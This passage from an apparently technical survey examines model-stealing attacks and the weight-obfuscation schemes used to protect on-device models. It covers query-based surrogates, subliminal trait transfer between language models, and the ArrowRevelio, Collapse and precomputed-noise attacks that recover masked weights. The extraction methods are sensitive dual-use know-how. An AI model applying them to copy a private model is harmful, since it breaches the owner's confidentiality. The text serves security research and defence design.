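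Wang and colleagues ran these two attacks and four older ones, first with the victim's own base model and then with a different public vision transformer. The table gives the best surrogate's accuracy in each case, in per cent.

| Task | Queries and a different base model | Queries and the victim's base model | The victim itself | Left to protect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 50.14 | 75.35 | 88.09 | 12.74 |
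| 256 kinds of object | 65.01 | 89.30 | 94.47 | 5.17 |
| 67 indoor scenes | 65.07 | 82.61 | 85.52 | 2.91 |
| 101 foods | 44.53 | 82.53 | 91.07 | 8.54 |
| 102 flowers | 61.16 | 93.74 | 98.66 | 4.92 |

On average, the victims reach 92%, while the surrogates reach 57% without the victim's base model and 85% with it. Using that base model closes about four-fifths of the gap, which leaves 7 percentage points for obfuscation to protect, and only 3 for the indoor scenes.

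The attackers in the left-hand column come closest to using queries alone, but they also start from a pretrained network. An attacker who trained a surrogate from scratch on 10,000 pictures would probably do worse.

The 28-point gap between the two surrogates may also overstate the value of sharing a base. The victims' base model learned from a very large collection of labelled images, while the other learned from a smaller collection by filling in hidden parts of images. Some of the gap could exist because the second model is a poorer starting point for classification. Separating the two explanations would require another base model as good as the victims'.

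The base model matters most when the attacker's queries are poor. KnockoffNets, one of the older attacks, sends the victim ordinary photographs from the web. On the bird task, it reached 70.95% with the victim's base model and 6.77% with the other one. Using pictures generated from the class names raised the 6.77% to 45.70%, even without query saving.

A surrogate that matches the victim's accuracy on a task does not necessarily reproduce everything an owner might want to hide. Wang and colleagues also trained a surrogate on the victim's training pictures, but with the other base model. Its answers were close to the victim's on the kind of pictures it was trained on and less close on arbitrary web photographs. Two models can name birds equally well but answer differently on other pictures, and their weights may have little in common.

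An owner who wants a lower baseline has to change the model's answers, for example by revealing less. With the victim's base model, the simpler of the two new attacks reached 75.35% accuracy on birds when the victim returned a probability for every class, and 67.00% when it returned only its chosen class. With the other base model, returning only the class had an inconsistent effect and sometimes raised accuracy.

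Another way is to train two adapters that solve the task about equally well but give outputs as different as possible, and pick one at random for each query. This cut KnockoffNets from about 71% to 21% on birds with the victim's base model, but weakened the paper's query-saving attack much less. On a customer's own machine, the program would have to choose using a secret key, since the customer controls the device's random numbers.

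### Fewer queries and some of the training data

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* includes a baseline with a much smaller budget. The attacker has the public base model and labelled examples amounting to at most 1% of the task's training set, about 670 sentences for a sentiment test and 3,900 for a logical inference test. The attacker's surrogate models averaged 62.51% over ten combinations of model and task, compared with 91.11% for an attacker with the same examples and the victim's actual weights.

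That leaves 29 points, about four times as many as in the image experiment. Much of the difference probably comes from the weak baseline. On the sentiment test, which has two possible answers, a surrogate built on the half-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 51.17%, barely better than chance. Each figure comes from a single training run. A customer who can query the program all day also need not stop at 670 sentences. The paper calls the baseline an empirical reference, not a formal bound.

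Designers of such protection schemes don't agree on how much data to allow the attacker. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) allows up to 10% of the training data, perhaps obtained through membership inference, which tests whether a model saw a given record in training. Its stated aim is to leave such an attacker with nothing better than a black-box surrogate. But a surrogate trained on 10% of the data may be far better than one trained on 1%, so the same obfuscated file could pass when compared with one surrogate and fail when compared with the other.

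In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) tested which kinds of attacker knowledge matter by training 180 surrogates against each of three image classifiers. They combined three surrogate architectures, four ways of choosing queries, five budgets from 1,000 to 45,000 queries, and three sources of images: the classifier's own data set, a similar public one, or an image generator. The classifiers returned only labels.

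Attackers without the original data could still mount an effective attack using generated pictures, with fewer queries than the victim had training examples. Earlier attacks without real data had needed about a hundred times as many queries for similar results. Attacks generally worked better when the attacker's pictures were more complex than the victim's training data, and worse when they were simpler.

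Oliynyk and colleagues also found that surrogates reproduce a victim's correct answers much more reliably than its mistakes, so a more accurate model is easier to copy faithfully. A surrogate trained from scratch copied a victim trained from scratch better than one that started from pretrained weights. As in Wang and colleagues' study, the attacker did worse without a starting point like the victim's.

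Studies of partly known data can mislead if the attacker's data accidentally overlaps with the victim's, because the attacker would then look stronger than the stated assumptions allow. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a guide to designing and evaluating model-stealing attacks, tells researchers to check for overlap with the victim's training or test data.

### Copying a language model from its text

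The attacker's gains are harder to determine with language models. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 70 billion weights, as the victim and built the surrogate from a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The attacker saw only text. With 1,000 queries, six extraction methods produced surrogates that averaged between 55.8% and 61.1% on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

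These scores don't show how much of the performance came from the victim, because the smaller Llama model could answer many of the questions before it was trained on any of the victim's text. The study also didn't compare a related starting model with an unrelated one. When it raised the budget from 100 to 10,000 queries for four of the methods, accuracy stayed flat for one, rose slightly for another and fell for the other two.

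The study also measures how well a surrogate solves the same problems separately from how closely it writes like the victim. One method, Model Leeching, trains the surrogate on short answers extracted from the victim's text. Its surrogate averaged 61.05% on the tests but scored only 0.073 for similarity to the victim's writing. A method that trains on complete answers averaged 59.10% and scored 0.349 for similarity. The baseline therefore depends on whether an owner wants to protect a distinctive style or mathematical skill.

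An online service may lose less than it seems by giving up control over its traffic. Liu and colleagues tested detectors for extraction attempts, and two recognised queries generated from templates and follow-up questions, but queries drawn from a fixed pool of ordinary questions looked much like normal use.

### Subliminal learning

A surrogate can learn more than the skills visible in the victim's answers. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can acquire a trait from another model's output even when the output has no apparent connection to the trait. They called this subliminal learning.

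*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which experimenters instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers and train a student model on the rest. After training, the student names cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by shared starting weights. Suppose that the student starts from the base weights w₀ and that the teacher has weights w₀ + d, where d is a small change from fine-tuning. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, it changes its weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the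 step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

$$d \cdot \eta J^{\top} J d \;=\; \eta \,\lVert J d \rVert^{2} \;\ge\; 0,$$

so to this approximation the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about.

A model with two weights shows why it matters that the student and teacher start from the same weights. Suppose the model answers a number question with the sum of its weights, and its first weight is its liking for cats. The base model has weights (2, 3). The owner makes the teacher by raising the first weight by 1, to (3, 3), which raises the answer from 5 to 6. A student that starts at (2, 3) and trains only on the number question moves both weights equally and ends at (2.5, 3.5), so its liking for cats rises half as much as the teacher's did. A student that starts at (5, 4) answers 9, must come down to 6, and ends at (3.5, 2.5).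 Its liking for cats falls because training mostly corrects for the difference between its unrelated starting point and the base model's.

This suggests that a shared start is necessary, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is. But newer experiments in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) contradict that. They used small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families, some of which share their initial weights, their training data or the order of that data. The researchers trained students on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal, and counted a run as a success if the student was more likely to name the animal than every control student.

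| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not data order (Pythia) | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initial weights (Pythia) | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither (Pythia) | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row showed some transfer, with far more successes than chance would produce. Transfer therefore does not require shared initial weights, but it is much stronger when both models come from the same finished base model. Shared initial weights alone do not explain the stronger transfer, since the median gain drops from 35.3 points to 6.0 when only the order of the training data changes. In the OLMo models, a shared training corpus helped slightly more than shared initial weights.

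Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappears when training updates all the student's weights instead of an adapter, but Tang and colleagues observed it in a small Pythia model after training all its weights. The effect also depends on context. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when given the same system prompt (standing instructions) as in training, and in 12.9% without one.

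A customer who trains the public base model on a private fine-tune's answers matches the setup in the table's top row. If the owner has given the private model an undisclosed preference, the customer's surrogate may acquire it from answers on unrelated topics, before the customer knows what to ask about. This would not violate the VBB definition, because the simulator could train the same surrogate. These experiments transferred simple preferences but did not recover weights or training data.

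The owner can make such transfer harder by having the program output only the words it chooses, not their probabilities. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, a few hundred distinct texts produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 did.

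## Recovering obfuscated weights when the base model is public

Several published schemes let a company run a private model on a customer's device while masking its weights with arithmetic that takes little compute. These schemes are not virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation, so the impossibility theorems do not predict that they fail, and their failures prove nothing about VBB obfuscation. But the failures follow the same pattern, because an attacker with the masked weights and the public base model learns far more than one who has the base model and can only send queries. Here the auxiliary input is a base model that anyone can download, whereas the theorems use one that has to be specially constructed.

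Masked weights also differ from an obfuscated program in that they give correct answers only with secrets kept inside a protected part of the customer's processor.

### An enclave and an untrusted GPU

That protected part is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, such as Intel SGX or Arm TrustZone. The hardware isolates its code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, so even the device's owner cannot read them. If the whole model ran inside the enclave, the customer could only send inputs and read answers, like the user of an online service. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) describes the goal as downgrading a white-box attacker, who can read the weights, to a black-box attacker.

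Running a language model entirely inside an enclave is too slow. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports that doing so raises latency to 112 times normal. Designers therefore split the work. Most of a model's arithmetic consists of multiplying a matrix X, which represents the text at some point in the network, by a matrix W of weights. The enclave gives a masked version of W to the GPU, which the customer controls, and the GPU does the multiplication. The enclave then removes the effect of the mask from the result. With the LoRO scheme, latency was only 1.49 times normal.

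A mask R of independent random numbers would hide W very well. But the enclave would then have to subtract XR from the GPU's answer, and computing XR takes as much work as computing XW. Fast schemes therefore use masks with structure that makes them quick to undo, and the attacks exploit this structure.

Most of the attacks below assume a customer who runs the model as intended but records everything the GPU receives. The customer also has the public base model that the owner fine-tuned to make the private one.

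### Why scaling and shuffling fail

Each column of a weight matrix is a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Several schemes multiply each column by a secret number, shuffle the columns into a secret order, or both. The enclave can undo this by dividing each number once and copying the columns back into their original order.

Scaling a column of weights changes its length and shuffling the columns changes their order, but neither changes a column's direction. Fine-tuning barely changes it either, so each masked column still points in almost the same direction as its counterpart in the public base model.

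For example, suppose the base model has the columns (3, 4) and (4, −3), and fine-tuning changes them to (3.1, 3.9) and (4.1, −2.9). The owner multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 2, then swaps them, so the GPU receives (8.2, −5.8) and (31, 39). The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine between (31, 39) and the public column (3, 4) is 0.9996, and with (4, −3) it is 0.03. So (31, 39) clearly matches (3, 4), and (8.2, −5.8) matches (4, −3) just as clearly. Matches are even clearer with more dimensions, since two unrelated arrows in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in size.

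Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, used this observation to build an attack called ArrowMatch and showed that five widely used schemes have the weakness. ArrowMatch finds the columns' secret order by comparing directions, then uses the private model's answers to some queries to adjust the columns' lengths, which gives a working copy.

### ArrowCloak

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues proposed a defence called ArrowCloak, which turns the arrows before shuffling them. The enclave adds up the private columns w₁, …, wₙ with random coefficients to get one mask vector v. It then replaces each column with

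$$\bar{w}_i = p_i w_i + q_i v,$$

where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers, and shuffles the results.

To undo the mask, the enclave multiplies X by the single vector v, subtracts the right multiple of the result from each column of the GPU's answer, and then divides and reorders as before. For BERT-base, a language model with 110 million weights, this takes 0.20% of the arithmetic that the protected multiplications would need inside the enclave. The saving in time is much smaller. Wang and colleagues measured total overhead 2.83 times lower than with the whole model inside an Intel SGX enclave. In a later prototype by other researchers, one block of BERT-base protected by ArrowCloak took 923 milliseconds, of which the GPU's multiplications took about 6. Most of the rest went on moving data to and from the enclave and removing the mask, which suggests why the saving in time is smaller.

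*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ArrowCloak defeats the ArrowMatch attack by making the masked columns nearly as unlike the public ones as random vectors are. ArrowMatch then achieves roughly what queries alone do.

### A reduction that runs the wrong way

Wang and colleagues also argued that undoing ArrowCloak is as hard as learning with errors (LWE), that is, finding s from a matrix A and the vector b = As + e with small random errors e. The masked weights satisfy an equation of the same shape:

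$$W_{\text{pre}} = W_{\text{obf}}\,T + (W_{\text{pre}} - W_{\text{vic}}).$$

W_pre is the public base model's matrix, W_vic is the private matrix, W_obf is the masked matrix, and T is the secret matrix that undoes the masking. The masked weights correspond to A, T to s, and the change made by fine-tuning to the errors.

A proof that ArrowCloak is at least as hard to break as LWE is to solve must start from an arbitrary LWE problem and disguise it as a set of masked weights, so that anyone who could unmask the weights could solve the problem. Wang and colleagues instead rewrote ArrowCloak to look like LWE. Even if the rewriting were exact, it would show only that someone who can solve LWE can break ArrowCloak, not that ArrowCloak is secure. The same reasoning would imply that ordinary linear equations are hard to solve, because they are LWE problems with zero error.

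Liu and colleagues found that the rewriting isn't exact either. LWE uses whole numbers modulo q, so Wang and colleagues multiplied every matrix by the same large factor and rounded. With a factor of 1,000, the equation 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 no longer holds, because the left side becomes 500 × 400 = 200,000 and the right side becomes 200. Taking remainders modulo q does not fix this.

LWE also requires A to be uniformly random and the errors to be independent of it, but in ArrowCloak both depend on the private weights. Wang and colleagues tested only whether the fine-tuning change, taken alone, looks like normally distributed noise of sufficient size. Liu and colleagues ran the normality test on six models. BERT passed in all 73 layers and GPT-2 in 39 of 48, but an image classifier passed in only one of 48, and two image generators failed in every layer.

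MOSAIC, a preprint that Chiang and colleagues released at the end of July 2026, also criticises the argument. According to Liu and colleagues, it points out that replacing the fine-tuning change with fresh, independent noise makes the outputs distinguishable from the real ones. Chiang and colleagues did not test whether anyone could recover the weights.

A scheme can be secure even if its security proof is wrong, so none of this shows that ArrowCloak is weak in practice.

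### Finding the shared direction

This masking is weak in practice because every column receives a multiple of the same vector v. Add a third coordinate to the earlier example, so that the public columns are (3, 4, 1) and (4, −3, 2), and suppose that v points along this third coordinate. The GPU might then receive (31, 39, 500) and (8.2, −5.8, −300). Comparing directions now misleads the attacker, because (31, 39, 500) has a cosine of 0.37 with the wrong public column and 0.29 with the right one. But an attacker who looks at both masked columns will see that their third coordinates are much larger than the others. Dropping the third coordinate from every column gives the two-dimensional example again, where the matches were obvious.

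In a real matrix, v can point in any direction, and the attacker has to estimate it. Liu and colleagues' attack, ArrowRevelio, takes the direction along which the masked columns vary most. This works because v is the sum of hundreds of columns and is much longer than any one of them. Let λ measure how much the mask makes the columns vary along v, and let δ bound the contribution of everything else in any direction. If û is the direction of greatest variation and θ is its angle to v, the variation along û is at most λcos²θ + δ, while the variation along v is at least λ − δ. Since û has the most variation of all directions, λcos²θ + δ ≥ λ − δ, and therefore

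$$\sin^2\theta \le \frac{2\delta}{\lambda}.$$

Under mild conditions, λ grows at least as fast as n² for a matrix with n columns, and δ/λ shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so wider matrices are easier to attack. In the worst layer of the three models that Liu and colleagues measured, δ/λ was just under 0.0006. For that value, the formula guarantees an error below 2 degrees, and the actual error was never more than 0.032 degrees.

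A shorter v would be harder to find, but it would also turn the columns less and leave them open to ArrowMatch again.

After the attacker removes this direction from both the masked and the public columns, each masked column again resembles one public column. ArrowRevelio pairs all the columns at once, estimates the secret numbers from the pairs, and reverses the masking, which recovers most of what fine-tuning changed. The attacker needs one masked copy of the weights and the public base model, but no queries or task data.

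| Model and task | Columns matched correctly (%) | Private model's accuracy (%) | Rebuilt model's accuracy (%) | Same answer from both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, 100 kinds of image | 99.95 | 92.37 | 90.78 | 94.39 |
| BERT-base, sentiment | 100.00 | 91.63 | 91.86 | 99.54 |
| GPT-2, sentiment | 100.00 | 90.83 | 91.06 | 97.94 |

The attack also matched 99.92% of the columns in a model that outlines polyps in medical images, and all of them in two image generators. The rebuilt generators were less faithful. For example, their images showed the right emoji but with different accessories and backgrounds, perhaps because small errors add up over the many steps of image generation. The whole attack took 11.5 seconds on BERT-base.

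BERT had passed all the checks on the errors, and ArrowRevelio still matched every column. Liu and colleagues also built a private model whose fine-tuning change was random noise drawn from a normal distribution, and the attack matched 99.9% of its columns.

As a control, Liu and colleagues repeated the attack on GPT-2 using a different public checkpoint as the base model, one with the same architecture that was pretrained separately. The attack matched 0.09% of the columns, and the rebuilt model was right 51.83% of the time on a task with two possible answers. With the correct base model, the figures were 100% and 91.06%. The masked weights were therefore almost useless without the right base model. An attacker with several candidates can identify the right one because it gives much clearer matches (a score of 0.80, against 0.01 for the other checkpoint).

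### Adding more mask directions

An obvious repair is to use r mask vectors instead of one, so that the attacker has to remove r directions. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-base, whose columns have 768 dimensions. The last column of the table gives the work the enclave does to remove the mask, as a share of the work it would do if it ran all the protected multiplications itself.

| Mask directions | Columns matched correctly (%) | Same answer from both models (%) | Enclave's work (%) |
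|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.00 | 99.54 | 0.2 |
| 64 | 100.00 | 95.53 | 12.5 |
| 128 | 100.00 | 90.02 | 25 |
| 256 | 100.00 | 74.43 | 50 |
| 512 | 99.98 | 48.05 | 100 |

The attacker still finds the secret order even with 512 mask directions, because 256 dimensions remain in which to compare the columns. But the rebuilt model gets worse, because the attacker cannot separate the private weights from the mask within the masked directions and in effect fills them in from the public base model. With 512 mask directions, only a third of the space still shows what fine-tuning changed, and the rebuilt model agrees with the private one no more often than a coin toss would.

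Removing r directions from a multiplication by a d₁ × d₂ matrix takes the enclave work proportional to r(d₁ + d₂), while the full multiplication takes d₁d₂. Over the 72 protected matrices of BERT-base, the ratio is r/512, so at r = 512 the enclave does as much arithmetic as if it had never used the GPU.

The agreement figures also understate the risk, because ArrowRevelio uses no queries. A customer could take the partly correct copy at 128 or 256 directions and train it further on the private model's answers, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

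### Four kinds of mask in one formula

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, whose black-box baseline appeared in the previous section, treats these schemes together. Its researchers observe that seven published schemes, including ArrowCloak, use only four operations, and that any combination of the four has the form

$$\widetilde{W} = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi.$$

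S is a sparse mask, which changes only a few entries of the matrix. L is a low-rank mask, whose columns all lie in an r-dimensional space for some small r. D scales the columns and Π shuffles them. ArrowCloak uses D, Π and L with r = 1.

Stacking more layers of masking produces nothing the formula doesn't already cover. Shuffling and then scaling has the same effect as scaling with reordered factors and then shuffling. Two low-rank masks add up to one low-rank mask, two sparse masks add up to one sparse mask, and both kinds stay low-rank or sparse after scaling and shuffling. The theorem therefore shows that every combination of the four operations is a special case of the formula. It does not show that the general case is secure, although the researchers call the formula the "security boundary" of the operations.

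They then attacked the general case with a method called Collapse, which works because none of the four operations hides a column's direction. Scaling and shuffling never mix columns, a sparse mask leaves almost every entry unchanged, and a low-rank mask changes only r dimensions.

Many of these schemes change their secrets regularly so that an attacker cannot gather information about one fixed mask, and Collapse exploits this too. The customer receives several differently masked copies of the same weights. In the terms of the theorems, each copy is dependent auxiliary input for the others, as Bob's recruiting program is for his travel program. Suppose each mask has two directions, and the attacker takes 32 columns from each of two copies. If these are the same 32 private columns, the 64 arrows span only 36 dimensions, 32 for the weights and two for each mask. If they are different columns,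 the arrows span more dimensions, up to 64. The attacker can therefore match up the columns of the copies without any base model. Comparing four aligned copies also reveals the low-rank masks. The researchers conclude that changing the secrets more often can make a scheme weaker.

The attacker uses the base model only at the end, to recover the original order of the columns and their approximate lengths. The attacker then fine-tunes the result on labelled examples amounting to at most 1% of the task's training set.

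The researchers tested Collapse on BERT-base, a vision transformer and two Qwen2.5 language models with up to 1.5 billion weights. The averages in the table compare with 62.51% for the black-box baseline and 91.11% for an attacker with the unmasked weights.

| Scheme | Masking operations | Accuracy of the copy made by Collapse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Sparse mask | 90.54 |
| LoRO | Low-rank mask | 90.63 |
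| TSQP | Scaling | 90.53 |
| TransLinkGuard | Shuffling | 90.59 |
| ArrowCloak | Low-rank mask, scaling and shuffling | 90.33 |
| General formula | All four | 89.97 |

Combining all four operations lowered the attacker's accuracy by only about half a percentage point compared with using any single one. Fine-tuning the masked weights without first undoing the masks gave about 40% accuracy, worse than starting from the public base model, so each scheme resists a naive attacker. Xiong et al. had reported a relative model-stealing accuracy of 0.94 for LoRO, against at least 3.37 for earlier schemes, but their tests predate Collapse.

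Each accuracy figure comes from a single training run. In a separate test on BERT-base, averaged over three runs, Collapse recovered the order of the columns perfectly and located the entries changed by the sparse mask with about 99% accuracy, so most of the recovery came from the steps before the final fine-tuning.

### Mixing the columns

The researchers also proposed a defence against their own attack. It mixes pairs of columns, so that each exposed column is a combination of two private ones, and it mixes the rows in a similar way. To undo the mixing cheaply, the enclave needs a mixing matrix that is mostly zeros and has an inverse that is also mostly zeros. A matrix built from small blocks such as

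$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \alpha \\ \beta & 1+\alpha\beta \end{pmatrix}$$

has this property, because the determinant of each block is 1. In the prototype, the extended scheme took 903 milliseconds for one block of BERT-base, about the same as ArrowCloak.

Against the extended scheme, Collapse produced copies with an average accuracy of 62.23% over nine combinations of model and task, compared with a black-box average of 62.40% for the same nine. The researchers tested only the original Collapse, did not try to adapt it to the new defence, and do not claim universal security.

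The average also makes the defence look better than it is. For the smaller Qwen model on the sentiment task, the copy reached 66.94%, compared with 51.17% for the black-box attacker. For BERT-base on logical inference, it reached 35.86%, compared with 45.80%. An attacker who did worse with the masked weights would ignore them, so those cases should not offset the ones where the weights helped.

An adapted attack might again start from the base model. The researchers note that GroupCover, an earlier scheme that also mixes columns, chooses which columns to mix by how close they are to each other. Since fine-tuning moves the columns so little, the public base model may help an attacker guess the groups. The researchers' own scheme avoids this weakness if it chooses the pairs at random.

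### How much more than queries

An owner most needs to know how much better an attack does with the masked weights than the best attack without them. Of these papers, only the one on Collapse reports its own result for an attacker with the same data but no masked weights. The gap between the two attacks is about 28 percentage points, but the attacker without the weights is weak, as the previous section explained, and a better query attack would probably shrink the gap considerably.

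Liu and colleagues give no black-box figure for ArrowRevelio, but the Collapse experiments include two of the same tasks, which allows a rough comparison. Black-box surrogates reached 68.44% on the image task and 58.20% with BERT on sentiment, while ArrowRevelio's copies reached 90.78% and 91.86%. The two papers used different private models, but their accuracies were within two points of each other.

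Recovering the weights is stronger evidence than matching the model's accuracy, which a surrogate can do with quite different weights. The most successful query attacks in the earlier sections recovered almost all the weights of networks with about 25,000 weights, and needed high-precision raw outputs. ArrowRevelio paired up every column in the protected layers of a 110-million-weight model without querying it. No known query attack comes close to recovering weights at this scale, however accurate its surrogate.

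### Noise from a fixed stock

In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe an attack that needs no public base model. It targets schemes like TransLinkGuard, which shuffle the weights and hide the data passing between the enclave and the GPU. Before sending a vector to the GPU, the enclave adds random noise m and shuffles the result. After the GPU returns its result, the enclave has to subtract the effect of the noise, mW, where W is one of the model's weight matrices.

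Computing mW for fresh noise inside the enclave takes more than 70 milliseconds per layer for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, or over two seconds per generated token. A faster method is to compute mW in advance for a few noise vectors, ten in these experiments. The enclave then makes new noise by combining these vectors with random coefficients, which takes 0.23 milliseconds per layer.

The noise uses fresh coefficients each time, but it always lies in the same ten-dimensional subspace of a 14,336-dimensional space. An attacker who can choose the inputs to the enclave's masking step can send zeros and get back only noise. About ten such samples reveal the whole subspace. The attacker can then filter that subspace out of every later answer, which exposes the secret order of the weights. ArrowCloak has the same weakness, because its mask always lies along one direction.

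Saini and colleagues ran the attack on a simulation of such a system. Recovering one layer's secrets took about 6.2 minutes for the 8-billion-weight model and about 101 minutes for a model with 405 billion weights. At 6.2 minutes each, the smaller model's 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The rebuilt 8-billion-weight model scored 82.34% on a test of school mathematics, the same as the original, and generated 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected system. A larger stock of noise vectors only lengthens the attack proportionally, and an enclave with 128 megabytes of memory can hold at most 56 of them per layer.

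This attack does not need the base model because it feeds chosen inputs to an internal step of the model, whereas ArrowRevelio only reads what the GPU receives. An ordinary user, who can only type prompts, could not supply those inputs.

Using fresh noise for every multiplication would stop the attack, but Saini and colleagues found it 37 to 55 times slower. With a 128-token prompt, the customer would wait 187 seconds for the first word instead of 3.6. According to *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the same tradeoff exists across the field, where the schemes with security guarantees are slow because they call the enclave so often, and the fast ones are insecure.

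## Which guarantees hold against an informed attacker

Auxiliary input defeats VBB obfuscation because the definition requires a simulator that works without seeing the code. Definitions that don't require such a simulator can still hold when the attacker has auxiliary input. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) holds whatever the attacker knows, while other guarantees hold as long as the attacker doesn't know too much about the secret. A model owner cares about how much each guarantee hides.

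### Why auxiliary input does not weaken iO

iO stays secure against an attacker who holds an auxiliary string z, even if z depends on both programs. Suppose some attacker could use z to tell apart the iO forms of two programs C₀ and C₁ that have the same size and compute the same function. For each program size, take the pair of programs and the z with which this attacker does best, and write that z into the attacker's code. The result is an attacker without auxiliary input that still tells the iO forms apart. The security of iO rules this out, because it covers attackers that contain any fixed string of polynomial length.

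This trick failed for VBB obfuscation because the simulator could have extra information written into it too. iO has no simulator, so it avoids this problem.

An attacker with a harmful auxiliary input z can still learn things from the obfuscated program. In Theorem 4.1 of Bitansky and colleagues, z reveals a bit b to anyone with a short program that matches C₀ on the list I. The obfuscated C₀ and the obfuscated C₁ both work, so the attacker learns b either way. The guarantee that the attacker can't tell which program was obfuscated still holds, but it does not protect b.

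iO also covers several releases at once. If a company ships a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of a model, one can swap the first for an equivalent program while treating the second as auxiliary input, and then swap the second. No efficient attacker notices either swap.

### The best possible obfuscation

Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007), in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, gave iO a more intuitive meaning. They call an obfuscator O best-possible if whatever an efficient attacker learns from O(C₁), some efficient algorithm can also learn from any program C₂ with the same size and function. An efficient obfuscator is best-possible exactly when it satisfies iO. iO implies best-possible because the algorithm can obfuscate C₂ itself and run the attacker on O(C₂), which is indistinguishable from O(C₁).

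If another obfuscator O′ turns a circuit C into one with at most s gates, then applying iO to C padded to s gates hides whatever O′ hides about C.

1. Pad C with useless gates until it has s gates, and do the same to O′(C) if it is shorter.
2. The two padded programs compute the same function, so their iO forms look alike.
3. Anyone who holds O′(C) can apply iO to it. The iO form of O′(C) therefore reveals nothing that O′(C) does not.

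Once C is padded to size s, its indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) reveals no more than O′(C), even to an attacker with auxiliary input. The owner needs to know s but not the obfuscator O′.

Even the best possible obfuscation may not hide a program's secrets. Goldwasser and Rothblum say that their definition gives "no absolute guarantee" about what stays hidden, and they illustrate this with ordered decision diagrams. Such a diagram reads the input bits in a fixed order, follows one of two arrows after each, and ends at 0 or 1. Every function has a unique smallest diagram, which can be found efficiently from any other diagram for the same function. An obfuscator that outputs the smallest diagram satisfies iO perfectly, since equivalent diagrams lead to identical outputs. But if the function checks for the password 101, the smallest diagram has a single path to 1, which follows the arrows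 for 1, 0 and 1, so anyone can read off the password. Every diagram for this function reveals the password, so only a different kind of program could hide it.

### What iO gives a model owner

If the owner reorders the 768 neurons in a hidden layer and moves their weights along with them, the new file computes the same function in exact arithmetic. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) hides which of the 768! orderings the owner used, but an attacker has no use for that information. It also hides details that never affect the output, such as unused weights or code comments.

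Neither iO nor the best-possible result implies that the weights stay secret. To conclude that they do, someone would have to show that at least one program of similar size computes the model and hides its weights. If such a program exists, iO with enough padding also hides the weights, even if nobody ever finds the program. If every program of similar size that computes the model reveals the weights, so does iO. Nobody seems to know which case applies to a trained language model.

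### Secrets that stay unpredictable

Other guarantees name the secret and restrict what the attacker may know about it. Let C_s be a program that contains a secret s, and let z be everything else the attacker has, which may depend on s. If s stays unpredictable given z, then no efficient algorithm can tell the two sides apart in

$$\big(O(C_s),\, z\big) \;\approx\; \big(D,\, z\big),$$

where D is a dummy program made without s. The obfuscators for compute-and-compare programs have this form, as do several for one-bit point functions, though they define "unpredictable" in different ways.

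The security condition must account for everything the attacker knows. Goldwasser and Rothblum mention a scheme by Canetti, Micciancio and Reingold for passwords drawn from a distribution with some min-entropy. The scheme relies on more general assumptions than Canetti's 1997 scheme, but it is not secure with auxiliary input.

Now let the secret be a private fine-tune of a public base model:

$$W_{\text{vic}} = W_{\text{pre}} + \Delta.$$

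The attacker has W_pre, so only the change Δ can be unpredictable. Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that guessing Δ = 0 already gives the attacker a good approximation to the private weights.

Δ may still contain a lot of information. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights of 4 bits each, and fine-tuning moves one weight in twenty by one step up or down. Knowing the base model reduces the attacker's unknown bits from as many as 32 billion to at most about 2.7 billion, which is still far too many to guess. But if the attacker also knows the training documents and the recipe, the only unknown left may be a 32-bit random seed.

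An attacker also learns from the model's answers. A wrong guess at a random password reveals almost nothing, but every answer from a language model depends on Δ. The surrogate experiments suggest that attackers can learn much of what Δ does without learning its entries, so an owner who wants to protect the model's abilities can't rely on Δ being hard to guess.

A more basic obstacle is that the known schemes of this form protect programs that reveal nothing until the user supplies the secret, but a model on sale has to produce outputs for every customer. The owner could put the model's decryption key in a digital locker that opens with a licence code. This would stop a thief without the code, but a paying customer could get the key and decrypt the weights.

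### A dense random mask

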